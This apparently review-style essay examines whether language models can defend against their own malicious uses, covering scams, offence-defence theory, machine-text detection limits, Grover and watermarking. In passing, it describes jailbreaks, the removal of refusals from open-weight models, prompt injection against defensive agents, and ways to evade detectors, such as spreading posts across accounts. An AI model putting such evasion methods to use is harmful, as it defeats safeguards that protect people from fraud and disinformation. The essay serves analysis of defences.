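# Are there malicious uses of language models that language models cannot help defend against?

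## What the question asks and what would count as a defence

A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. It can write a fraudulent email, such as a message in a bank's name that asks the reader to confirm a password. If the recipient pastes the email into the same model and asks whether it is genuine, the model can also identify it as a probable fraud. People often conclude from cases like this that language models can help defend against every malicious use of language models. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. Attackers could use a model to automate the messages, and defenders could use one to screen them out.

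People use language models both to run scams and to recognise them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used the company's models to write and translate messages to their targets. One operation, likely Cambodian, used a model to write text messages that it sent in bulk to American phone numbers. People also asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, about suspicious messages millions of times a month, and for every scam operation described, OpenAI saw the model help someone recognise the scam. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams.

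That ratio is less reassuring than it looks because it counts uses, and one use by a scammer can reach many more people than one use by a target. A scammer who asks once for a text message can send it to a hundred thousand phones, while a target who asks once protects one person, and only if that person was already suspicious enough to ask. The ratio also leaves out scammers who use models that OpenAI does not run. It is therefore not enough to know that a model can help both scammers and targets without also knowing how well it helps each and how much harm remains.

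### Terms

A use of a language model is malicious if the person or organisation using it intends to deceive, steal from, coerce or injure others. This excludes accidents and honest mistakes. The definition is not neutral, because people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a government that uses a model to search its critics' messages will usually call this security. Anderljung and Hazell make the same point about their own, similar definition.

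The offence-defence balance compares how easy it is to carry out an attack with how easy it is to prevent it or limit its harm. The phrase comes from military studies, where it referred to how much each side must invest to win, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe applied it to cybersecurity in 2019.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict its use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, stresses that such a release is irreversible, because copies survive even after a hosting site removes the original.

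Three more terms help describe how well a detector works. Suppose a filter examines 1,000 emails, of which 100 are fraudulent, and flags 90 of the fraudulent ones and 9 of the 900 harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags, is 90 percent. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 1 percent. The base rate, the share of all items that are attacks, is 10 percent. When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber correctly flagged attacks.

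### Earlier attempts at an answer

The question is older than ChatGPT. In February 2017, a workshop at the University of Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A year later, Brundage, Avin and 24 co-authors published a report that grew out of it, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They tried to work out where attackers and defenders would stand after five years or more, once both sides were using AI widely. They pointed out that the features that make AI attacks cheap and easy to repeat do the same for defences, as spam filters and malware detectors already showed. They expected defenders to do well wherever a solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits people's existing incentives.

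They thought it much harder to secure a person against manipulation than a machine against intrusion. They also noticed that defences spread unevenly. Governments and large companies protect themselves as soon as the tools exist and are worth the cost, while small businesses, poorer states and individuals depend on somebody building the defence into a product that is cheap or that they already use. They concluded that AI-based defence is "not a panacea", and wrote that they "analyze, but do not conclusively resolve" the long-run balance between attack and defence.

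Six years later it was still unresolved. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) surveyed 18 unsolved problems and listed more than 200 research questions about them. They observed that intruders and security teams could use the same models to search code for flaws, and called how the balance between the two would shift "an open problem". They also asked how developers could make models better at spotting falsehoods while keeping them from producing sophisticated ones, and how models could detect and counter misinformation written by other models. They had some hope that a model could explain why a claim is false and find sources that contradict it.

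For cybersecurity, at least, these questions from 2024 were still open in 2026. Bengio and colleagues (2026) found it uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the possible changes in the balance as "both significant and difficult to measure".

The question may be hard to answer partly because a single balance between attack and defence covers too many different uses. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more varies from field to field. People who worked on AI had taken their expectations from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often favours the defence, and the paper warns against assuming the same elsewhere. By the same logic, a general conclusion about AI and security would tell us little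 about romance fraud or the design of a virus. It makes more sense to consider each malicious use separately and ask where a model could intervene.

### Where a model can defend

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find those places. It follows an AI capability from its development through its spread to users, a harmful use, the initial harm and the wider consequences. In the paper's example, a criminal automates spear phishing emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses. Language models can help the defence in four ways. The developer's model can refuse to produce the material. A model can also detect the attack, reduce its effect, for instance by warning the target or repairing the flaw that the attacker meant to exploit, and help with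 recovery.

The earliest defence is refusal, in which developers train their models to decline harmful requests. Developers can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. OpenAI reported that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). That claim covers only openly malicious requests, and most of what the scammers wanted from ChatGPT was simple work such as translation. A request to translate a friendly message about investing looks the same whoever sends it. One network, very likely Nigerian, asked the model to check its advertisements against a platform's published rules. Attackers can also try jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt to get around the model's safeguards. Anwar and colleagues saw this as a remaining problem for any plan to have models decline phishing requests. Refusal also constrains only attackers who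 need the developer's own copy, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it until the refusals disappear.

Detection starts once the material exists. A model examines an email, a social media account or a piece of code and classifies it as suspicious or harmless. It can look for signs of an attack, such as a request for a password, or for signs that a machine wrote the text. Signs of machine authorship do little to help a bank's customer spot fraud, since honest firms also write with models and fraudsters can still write by hand. But they may be the only signs that matter to a researcher who wants human answers to a survey.

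An attack that nobody detects may still fail. If a security team has used a model to find a software flaw and write the repair, an intruder who tries that flaw a week later will fail. Warnings and training work by preparing the target. For the arms manufacturer, Bernardi and colleagues suggest teaching staff to recognise phishing and using tools that alert them to suspect emails. They also suggest letting very few employees open the sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, which is a sound precaution that doesn't require a model.

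Recovery limits the damage after an attack has succeeded. The National Academies say that recent advances have substantially expanded the ability of models to help with remediation and response. A model might trace what an intruder accessed, or draft a fraud victim's complaint to the bank. How much this helps depends on the harm. A company can restore its files from a backup, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. But some harms can't be reversed, such as a secret police force learning the name of an anonymous critic, or people dying of an engineered disease.

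### Three readings of the question

Whether there are malicious uses that language models cannot help defend against can mean any of the following:

1. Is there a malicious use against which language models give no help at all?
2. Is there one where they help, but leave the harm above its level before language models?
3. Is there one where models are not enough without other measures, such as identity checks or physical controls?

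"No help at all" is a very demanding standard. A use meets it only if models cannot help by refusing the request, detecting the misuse, limiting the harm or aiding recovery. A model that cannot tell a forged letter from a real one, for example, may still help the victim report it. Because any useful contribution counts as help, finding that models always give some would be only slightly reassuring. The help could be tiny or come too late to matter.

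Harm that stays above its old level is the more serious possibility, and it can occur even where the defence works very well. As a rough model, take the total harm *H* from some kind of attack to be the number of attempts *N*, times the share *s* that succeed, times the average loss *L* from a success:

*H = N × s × L*

Suppose fraudsters used to send 100,000 messages, one in 1,000 succeeded, and each success cost the victim $1,000, for a total loss of $100,000. Now models let the fraudsters send ten times as many messages, while better filters, which also run on models, cut the share that succeed by 80 percent. The total loss still doubles to $200,000. It returns to its old level only if something else improves, such as victims recovering half their money. Refusal acts mainly on *N*, detection and blunting on *s*, and recovery on *L*. Attackers may use models to raise all three.

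The comparison needs a fixed starting point. Policy discussions often use marginal risk instead, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They also note that each release can add an acceptable amount of risk while the total keeps rising. Comparing with the time before language models avoids this problem, but it requires records that often do not exist. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-assisted scams are remain limited, and that a rise in recorded cyberattacks could come from better detection as well as from AI. The comparison therefore relies heavily on experiments, which can measure how many people a machine-written message deceives or how many such messages a filter catches. These experiments provide a good deal of evidence about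 *s* but much less about *N* or *L*.

Harm may stay at its old level because of something unrelated to models, so whether models are enough on their own is a separate question. Anderljung and Hazell point out that many misuses need more than AI. Someone who designs a toxin with a model still has to obtain the ingredients, and much of the export control around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts access to chemicals and their precursors rather than information about them. A covert influence campaign needs accounts that look authentic, which a platform can make scarcer by checking identity documents or charging a small subscription fee. Bengio and colleagues add DNA order screening, which lets suppliers catch dangerous genetic sequences before producing them, and multi-factor authentication, which prevents someone from opening an account with a stolen password alone.

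A yes on this reading need not be alarming, because security has always combined measures that do different jobs, such as spam filters and door locks. It is worrying when the other measure doesn't exist or burdens honest people too heavily. For example, a platform that requires identity documents to keep out fake accounts also excludes dissidents who have good reason not to give their names.

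## General arguments that defence will or will not keep pace

There are several general arguments that better models will help defenders more than attackers, and several that they will help attackers more. Each has a serious reply, and the strength of the reply usually depends on the kind of attack.

### Advantages of defenders

A developer can give defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone else, so that they can fix weaknesses while attackers still have older tools. This does little for defenders who cannot act before the wider release. Safeguards can also keep defenders from using a model at all. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that avoids every topic related to children, and so refuses people who investigate child abuse as well as abusers. The investigators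 may then have to use open-weight models, which abusers already exploit.

Defenders also hold more data. A large email provider sees attacks on all its customers, while a fraudster sees only the replies to his own messages. But records of old attacks help only if new attacks resemble them. Platforms find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing the digital fingerprints of uploaded images with a shared list. That worked while the same few hundred thousand images kept circulating, but a model can produce any number of new images that won't be on the list.

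Most online attacks pass through an email service, a social network, a phone company or a bank, which can block them for all its customers at once. This may be the defenders' best advantage, because the customers don't have to do anything. But the company must inspect what passes through. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* points out that catching criminals who fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone might require someone to monitor calls, pay for a lot of computation and flag some ordinary conversations by mistake. Attackers can also keep what they post within a platform's rules. Specialists told Kelley and colleagues about extremists who post entertaining material on large networks, with links that lead viewers to more extreme material elsewhere.

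Finally, defenders can pool what they learn. By early 2024 an industry database of terrorist material held more than 2.3 million hashes, covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. But attackers pool knowledge too. For example, people who use models to make abuse images trade tips on retraining the models. If a detector is available to everyone, attackers can also test their output against it and adjust that output until it gets past. Many defenders still struggle to exchange lists and tools, including the hotlines, police forces and companies that the child-safety specialists described.

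Another argument for optimism is that death rates from armed conflict show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons, so perhaps the balance between attack and defence rarely changes. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure that balance. The objection seems right, since a state that could easily attack its neighbour may hold back for fear of retaliation, a threat that is much weaker for an anonymous fraudster.

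### Advantages of attackers

A defence has to work against every attack, but an attacker needs only one that gets through. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop at Google in June 2023, quotes an old computer security saying that defenders work with universal quantifiers and attackers with existential ones. Someone who disguises malicious code, for example, needs to find just one disguise that the scanner misses. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and more than 99 percent after 5,000.

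One argument that defence can keep pace is that many attacks consist of several steps, and the attacker must succeed at all of them while the defender only has to stop one. A fraudster must open an account, reach a victim, win the victim's trust and move the money, and different organisations can interfere at each point. If an attack must pass three independent checks that each stop 90 percent of attacks, only 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. But the checks may not be independent. Three filters that run on the same language model, for example, will tend to miss the same messages. The harm from a single success also matters, since a large bank can absorb the loss from one fraud, but one release of an engineered disease could be catastrophic.

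Defenders also adopt new tools slowly. Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which makes the tools hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential. A hospital cannot install a filter that sometimes deletes laboratory results. Attackers don't have this constraint, because a fraudster can use a tool that fails nine times in ten. Central deployment avoids some of the delay, because an email provider that improves its filter protects its customers without their having to do anything. Attackers can also be slow to adopt new tools. One specialist at workshops run by Kelley and colleagues said that abusers were still experimenting with chatbots, and that the methods of well-funded groups would take time to reach others.

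Those who could stop an attack often don't bear the loss when it succeeds. A phone company that carries a fraudulent text message may lose nothing when the message tricks a customer into emptying a savings account. A specialist in online hate feared that once cheap software removed most of the obvious abuse, executives would dismiss the human moderators who understand coded abuse. Barrett and colleagues suggest making developers and providers of models legally liable for harm that more careful work could have prevented. Liability would give companies a reason to use existing defences, but it would not help where no good defence exists or against a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home.

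Finally, attackers can choose the weakest target. Participants in the workshops had seen people who make fake sexual images move from celebrities to teachers and schoolchildren, since a model needs only one photograph and the abuser no longer needs editing skills. One participant doubted that a platform would help an unknown victim as quickly as it would help Taylor Swift. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) adds that communities with poor internet access or little technical knowledge may be unable to use AI to defend themselves. Weak targets often have less to steal, so driving criminals from banks to small shops may still reduce the loss from each successful attack. But small targets used to be safe partly because they weren't worth the effort, and models reduce that effort.

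### What happens when attempts multiply

The formula in the previous section, *H = N × s × L*, combined two things under *s*: whether a defence blocks an attack, and whether an attack that gets through succeeds. To separate them, let *b* be the share of attempts that a filter blocks and *r* the share of the remaining attempts that succeed:

*H = N × (1 − b) × r × L*

Suppose fraudsters send one million messages and a filter blocks 99 percent of them, so that 10,000 arrive. If models let the fraudsters send ten million, the same filter lets 100,000 through. The harm has risen tenfold although the filter works as well as before. To hold harm constant, the filter must now block 99.9 percent, which means cutting its miss rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the new messages also persuade three times the share of recipients, it has to block about 99.97 percent. A filter can usually catch more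 attacks by flagging more messages, but it then blocks more legitimate ones too.

Attempts could rise tenfold partly because a lower cost makes more of them profitable. Suppose 1 percent of messages get past the filter, one in 1,000 of those succeeds, and each success earns the fraudster $1,000. Each message sent then earns one cent on average. If a message costs two cents to write and send, the fraud loses money. If a model cuts that cost to a fifth of a cent, the fraud is profitable until the filter blocks more than 99.8 percent of messages. A filter that used to discourage fraudsters may therefore stop doing so when models lower their costs.

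The calculation holds *r* and *L* fixed, which is too pessimistic for some crimes. People who receive ten fraudulent messages a day instead of one will not lose ten times as much money, because their money is limited and they may grow suspicious. Volume can also help defenders, because bulk attacks often look alike. In 2023, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States, received more than a million reports in one day for the first time. Kelley and colleagues say that a single viral meme caused the surge, and that the centre coped only because software could group the copies. They worry that a model could produce a million different images, which the software could not group in the same way.

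A high volume of attacks harms defenders most when people have to examine each item. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes models that write plausible but false security reports in seconds, which experts then spend hours or even days reviewing. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in proposed software fixes. In that research, the attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defence, and automated defences detected only around 62 percent of attacks. According to the paper, defensive AI might restore the balance in the long run, but AI agents that defend a system can themselves be attacked, for instance through instructions hidden in the material they read.

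### When more effort on both sides helps the defence

So far, the defender has had to keep up with a growing number of attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, reached a more hopeful result for some kinds of conflict. They found that when both sides invest more, this can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, if a wall covers half a border, the attacker can go round it. Doubling the defender's budget closes the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first.

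They applied the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find a share *p* of them independently. The attacker finds 100·*p* flaws. The defender has missed a share 1 − *p* of those, so the number the attacker can still use is:

*100 · p(1 − p)*

If both sides find 10 percent of a program's flaws, the attacker can use 9 percent of the total. If both find half, the attacker can use 25 percent, which is the maximum. Beyond that point, better searching helps the defender. The attacker can use only 9 percent when both sides find 90 percent, and none when both find them all. If better models raise the share of flaws that both sides find, the same improvement can therefore make a program less safe today and safer later.

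The example assumes a finite pool of flaws, with none added during the search, and instant repair of every flaw the defender finds. Neither assumption is quite true. Programmers keep writing code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. Repairs also take time, and until a flaw is repaired it is as useful to an attacker as one the defender has missed. The independence assumption, by contrast, understates the defender's position. If both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws, fewer remain that only the attacker knows about, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show favours the defender. They called the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous for this reason.

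The hopeful result also assumes that attacker and defender put in equal effort. If the attacker finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender finds 50, the attacker can use 45 on average. If the defender doesn't look for any, the attacker can use all 90. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this objection, arguing that the hopeful result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Even if both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws, the formula leaves the attacker with about one, which may be enough to break in.

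Garfinkel and Dafoe also set out four conditions that together guarantee the pattern of attackers gaining first and defenders later:

1. Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
3. With less investment, the attacker can find a gap.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

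Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. In the simple model they use, *A* missiles face *D* interceptors, each interceptor destroys its missile with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is:

*Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)*

Suppose each of a ship's interceptors stops a missile 90 percent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. To get back to an average of one hit, the ship needs two interceptors for each missile, or 200. The defender therefore needs twenty times as many interceptors when the attacker fires ten times as many missiles.

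Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work. Fraudulent messages seem more like missiles than software flaws, because blocking one message does nothing to stop the next, whereas repairing a flaw removes it for good. A filter is cheaper to scale up than a missile interceptor, since it can examine ten times as many messages at little extra cost. But if attackers send ten times as many fraudulent messages, ten times as many will get through unless the filter becomes more accurate.

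### When the same knowledge helps both sides

The software example works partly because a defender who knows about a flaw has most of what they need to fix it. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 paper by Dafoe and Toby Shevlane on publishing research, examines how often this is true outside software.

On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can use it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply a discovery but couldn't have made it, a range of ability that they call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into that range depends on what researchers release. Code mainly helps less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could rebuild it from the paper. A model's trained parameters help people who can't afford to train one.

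How much a published discovery helps defenders depends on whether they would have made it themselves, how many more people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. Programmers can often write a repair for a software flaw within weeks, and the repair removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. The master-key systems used in hotels and office buildings are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge is worse still, because it helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

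Shevlane and Dafoe expected misuse of AI to be harder to defend against, on average, than software flaws. Models imitate people, so attackers can use them to exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which a software update cannot fix. They also thought large technology companies would often discover what they needed on their own, in which case publishing it would mainly help attackers. They presented these conclusions as tentative and supported them with examples rather than measurements.

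Corsi and colleagues offer a broader list of what tips the balance. They name six factors, each with two parts, and apply them to disinformation:

| Factor | What it covers | Example from disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | Range of subjects and depth in each | Medical knowledge makes false health advice more convincing, but also helps a model spot subtle errors |
| Access and control | Who can use the model and how finely they can direct it | Detailed instructions let a propagandist imitate a particular style |
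| Adaptability | How easily people can retrain the model or transfer its abilities | Propagandists can remove safeguards, and platforms can update detectors |
| Release and spread | How the developer distributes the model and where it can run | A developer can monitor use of its own service, but not of downloaded copies |
| Safeguards | Technical limits, monitoring and audits | Unusually heavy use can reveal a campaign |
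| Social and political setting | International stability and strength of regulation | Foreign governments may target an election in an unstable country |

Most of these factors can help either side, so the list is better for comparing cases than for predicting which side will win. Corsi and colleagues do think attacks are often easier to develop and deploy, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They leave the question of how to measure the factors to later research.

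### What specialists expect

In all five workshops that Kelley and colleagues held between March 2024 and January 2025, specialists in Trust & Safety, the work of protecting people from harmful content and conduct online, expected language models to help attackers get ahead of existing defences at first and to give defenders much better tools later. The six-hour workshops covered child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism, respectively. The 43 participants came from 15 countries and included people from companies, universities and civil society.

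Beyond that, their expectations differed a good deal by field:

- **Child safety.** Here the change was most abrupt, because lists of known images do not catch new ones. One participant said that reports and other work sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. The specialists thought that the whole system needed rebuilding, with models that can recognise new abuse images and spare moderators from viewing the worst of them.
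- **Scams.** Participants saw a faster version of an existing arms race. Defenders already use AI against many of these threats, and the savings in cost and time are available to both sides, so the specialists expected the present uneasy balance to continue.
- **Elections.** False and misleading material was already overwhelming the available defences, and attackers backed by governments already had more resources. Participants therefore expected models to make a modest difference. They doubted that moderation could become fully automatic, but had some hope for records of where content came from.
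- **Hate and harassment.** The specialists described a defence that was already failing. In the longer run, they hoped that models would learn to judge coded insults and cultural context, including in languages for which platforms often have no human moderators.
- **Violent extremism.** Extremists recruit, raise money, train and plan as well as publish propaganda, and models could help them or their opponents at most of these steps. Participants had seen images of landscapes with fragments of propaganda worked into them, which followers recognised and moderation systems missed.

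These differences are a reason to doubt any single forecast for all malicious uses. A better filter might help defence keep pace with scams, but it would do little about election material that breaks no rule.

The shared expectation that defenders will gain later is weaker evidence than it may seem, mainly because the study collected expectations and did not measure whether any defence worked. Participants first discussed attackers and were then asked to write an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which generative AI reduced harm in their field. People who have just written such a story are likely to sound hopeful about defence. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have influenced what people said, but argue that open discussion and the participants' existing opinions counteracted this. They also caution that they had only one group for each field and that views may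 change with the technology. Four of the five researchers worked at Google, which hosted the workshops.

Barrett and colleagues, reporting on a 2023 workshop, are less definite. They predict several years of uncertainty and take no position on which side will benefit in the long run. They also acknowledge that their report is biased towards the participants' views.

### Resilience

If defenders can't block every attack, they can try to make successful attacks less harmful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this resilience must become central to managing AI risks, and call it "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case measures that depend on keeping models away from attackers, or on training models to behave well, will not be enough. In the formula above, resilience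 mainly reduces *L*, the loss from each successful attack. It also doesn't require defenders to predict the exact attack. Backups, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

Resilience helps much less against irreversible harm, but the strongest objection to relying on it is that it is slow to build. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that the pace of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how fast AI transforms society, and building resilience is itself organisational change. Hospitals, banks and governments have to find money, train staff and agree on procedures, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe a similar gap in US critical infrastructure, where they say the adoption of AI is outrunning the ability to guard against its risks.

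Kapoor and colleagues could answer that slow change is a reason to begin now, and that criminals have bottlenecks too. A fraud network still needs bank accounts and people to move the money, which a better language model does not provide. This argument is stronger for organised fraud than for attacks one person can carry out alone with a downloaded model.

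## Machine-written news and the limits of detecting machine text

Fake news was one of the first malicious uses for which researchers tested the same language model as both attacker and defender. In 2019, people still wrote most of the disinformation online. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) expected propagandists to use language models once the models were good enough, so they built one, called Grover, to study the threat in advance.

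### Grover

Grover could write a complete news article from a headline, a date and the name of a website. Given a headline about a link between vaccines and autism and the name of a well-known newspaper, it produced an article in roughly that newspaper's style. Paid raters scored articles for trustworthiness on a scale of up to 3. Articles from propaganda websites averaged 2.19, while Grover's versions of them averaged 2.42. For ordinary news, raters thought Grover's articles were worse than the human originals.

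The researchers then turned Grover into a detector by training a copy from slightly earlier in its training to classify articles as human or machine, using 5,000 of each. On new articles, half of them written by people, it was right 92 percent of the time. The best detectors built on other language models reached 73 percent, and guessing would have given 50 percent.

Grover was good at detecting its own articles because of two flaws in how it wrote. First, it had learned to predict the next word in articles by people, but when it wrote, it had to continue from its own words, so small oddities accumulated and the text drifted further from human writing as it got longer. A developer can limit this drift by restricting the model to the likelier words at each step, for instance by excluding the least likely words that together make up 4 percent of the probability. This restriction causes the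 second flaw, which is that the text lacks the unlikely words people sometimes use. If each word in a human article has a 96 percent chance of being in the permitted range, the chance that 100 words in a row all are is 0.96^100, or 1.7 percent. For 500 words it is about one in 700 million. A long article with no unlikely words is therefore almost certainly machine-written.

Detecting this requires knowing which words the generator gave a low probability. A copy of Grover ranked words in almost the same way as the original. Zellers and colleagues thought this could explain why other models, which ranked words differently, were less accurate detectors.

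The generator was also the best detector, so the team had a reason to release it. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers wrote that researchers needed the model to work on defences. Zellers also argued that such models were still too weak to do much damage, and that a serious adversary could train a larger one anyway, since Grover had cost only $35,000. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups.

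Grover's 92 percent accuracy depended on conditions that a real defender might not have. When the smallest version of Grover had to detect articles by the largest, accuracy fell to 71 percent. With only a few dozen or a few hundred articles from the largest version to learn from, the detector did little better than guessing, although adding articles from a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78 percent. So even in this early and favourable case, an attacker with a larger, private model would have had an advantage.

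### A limit on every detector

Grover's articles were detectable because Grover imitated people imperfectly, so text from better models might be harder to detect. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can perform.

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two sources of text differ. Imagine a list of every possible text, with the probability that a person would write it and the probability that a machine would. TV is half the sum of the differences between these probabilities, ignoring their signs:

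*TV = ½ · Σ |P(text from a person) − P(text from a machine)|*

It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

The other quantity, AUROC, measures how well a detector ranks texts. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a graph of the detection rate against the false-positive rate.) The theorem is:

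*AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2*

If TV is 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC of at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.875.

The proof uses the fact that TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. Adding up this limit over every false-positive rate gives the formula. The limit on the detection rate is often more useful in practice than the formula. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags only 1 percent of human texts can catch at most 21 percent of machine texts. To catch 90 percent at the same false-positive rate, TV must be at least 0.89.

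The theorem does not show that TV is small for current models. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models come closer to human writing, and acknowledged that measuring the true TV is extremely hard. They found that larger models had a lower TV in a small artificial language, where they could calculate it exactly, and in estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. But to make the GPT-2 estimates possible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which throws away most of what a detector could use.

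Later tests of detectors suggest that TV can be very large. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared news articles by people with articles on the same subjects by four leading models. Pangram, a commercial detector, had an AUROC of at least 0.9999 for each model, which, by the theorem, is possible only if TV is at least 0.98. These figures are estimates based on a sample of 300 human articles, but they leave little doubt that the models' news writing was recognisable when the researchers used plain prompts.

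But a high TV for one set of articles does not guarantee a high TV for the next. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, because a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently. There is no single distribution of machine writing either, since a model's output changes with its instructions, its later training and any editing. An attacker can vary these to look for a distribution closer to human writing. The theorem is therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker might achieve than to the text most people get from a chatbot.

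### Many texts from one source

Sadasivan and colleagues' limit applies to whatever the detector examines, and they considered one passage at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that defenders often have many passages to examine. A social network that suspects an account can check everything it has posted. Small differences add up across posts, so two sources that are hard to distinguish using one post become easier to distinguish using a hundred. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so if TV halves, the detector needs about four times as many.

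For example, suppose a feature, such as a particular way of opening a sentence, appears in 60 percent of machine posts and 40 percent of human posts. A detector that labels every post with the feature machine-written, and every other post human, is right 60 percent of the time. If it labels several posts from one account and gives the account the most common label, it is right about 75 percent of the time with 11 posts, about 98 percent with 101, and about 99.8 percent with 201.

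Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results, since one describes what happens as the sources become more alike and the other describes how more evidence can exploit the remaining difference. But the reply depends on two conditions that an attacker can try to break.

The calculation assumes that the posts are independent. If an account posts the same message 101 times with slight changes, the extra copies add little evidence about who wrote it. Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a version of their result for dependent texts, in which the benefit of more texts depends on how many independent groups they form. Repetition has a drawback for the attacker, though, because software can find near-copies without knowing whether a machine wrote them.

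The posts must also come from one known source. If the attacker spreads 101 posts over 101 accounts, the detector has only one post from each and is again right 60 percent of the time. It could combine the posts if there were evidence besides the wording that the accounts belonged together, such as all of them posting at the same moments. Similarly, a detector can combine the evidence from hundreds of articles that a website publishes under its own name, but a propagandist can instead publish a few articles on each of many new websites.

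Even then, an official could learn that machine text was common among the comments on a proposed law, without being able to say which comments to discard. Suppose the law receives 10,000 comments, and the feature appears in 4,200 of them. If people wrote them all, it should appear in about 4,000, give or take 50 or so. The excess suggests that machines wrote around 1,000 of the comments. But this estimate requires knowing how often the feature appears in comments that people write, and that changes as people pick up habits from the models they use.

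### Watermarks

Instead of looking for accidental traces, a developer can add a deliberate one. A watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but that software can detect. In a widely used method that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, the model writes as follows:

1. Before each word, a random-number generator with a secret setting uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
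2. The model slightly favours green words.
3. Anyone who knows the secret can later rebuild the lists and count the green words.

If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who writes 300 words will use about 150 green ones, and almost never more than 180. A model that chooses green words 70 percent of the time will use about 210. The developer has deliberately raised the theorem's TV, so a model can write as fluently as a person and still be easy to detect. In a test on news articles, this method caught 99.8 percent of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

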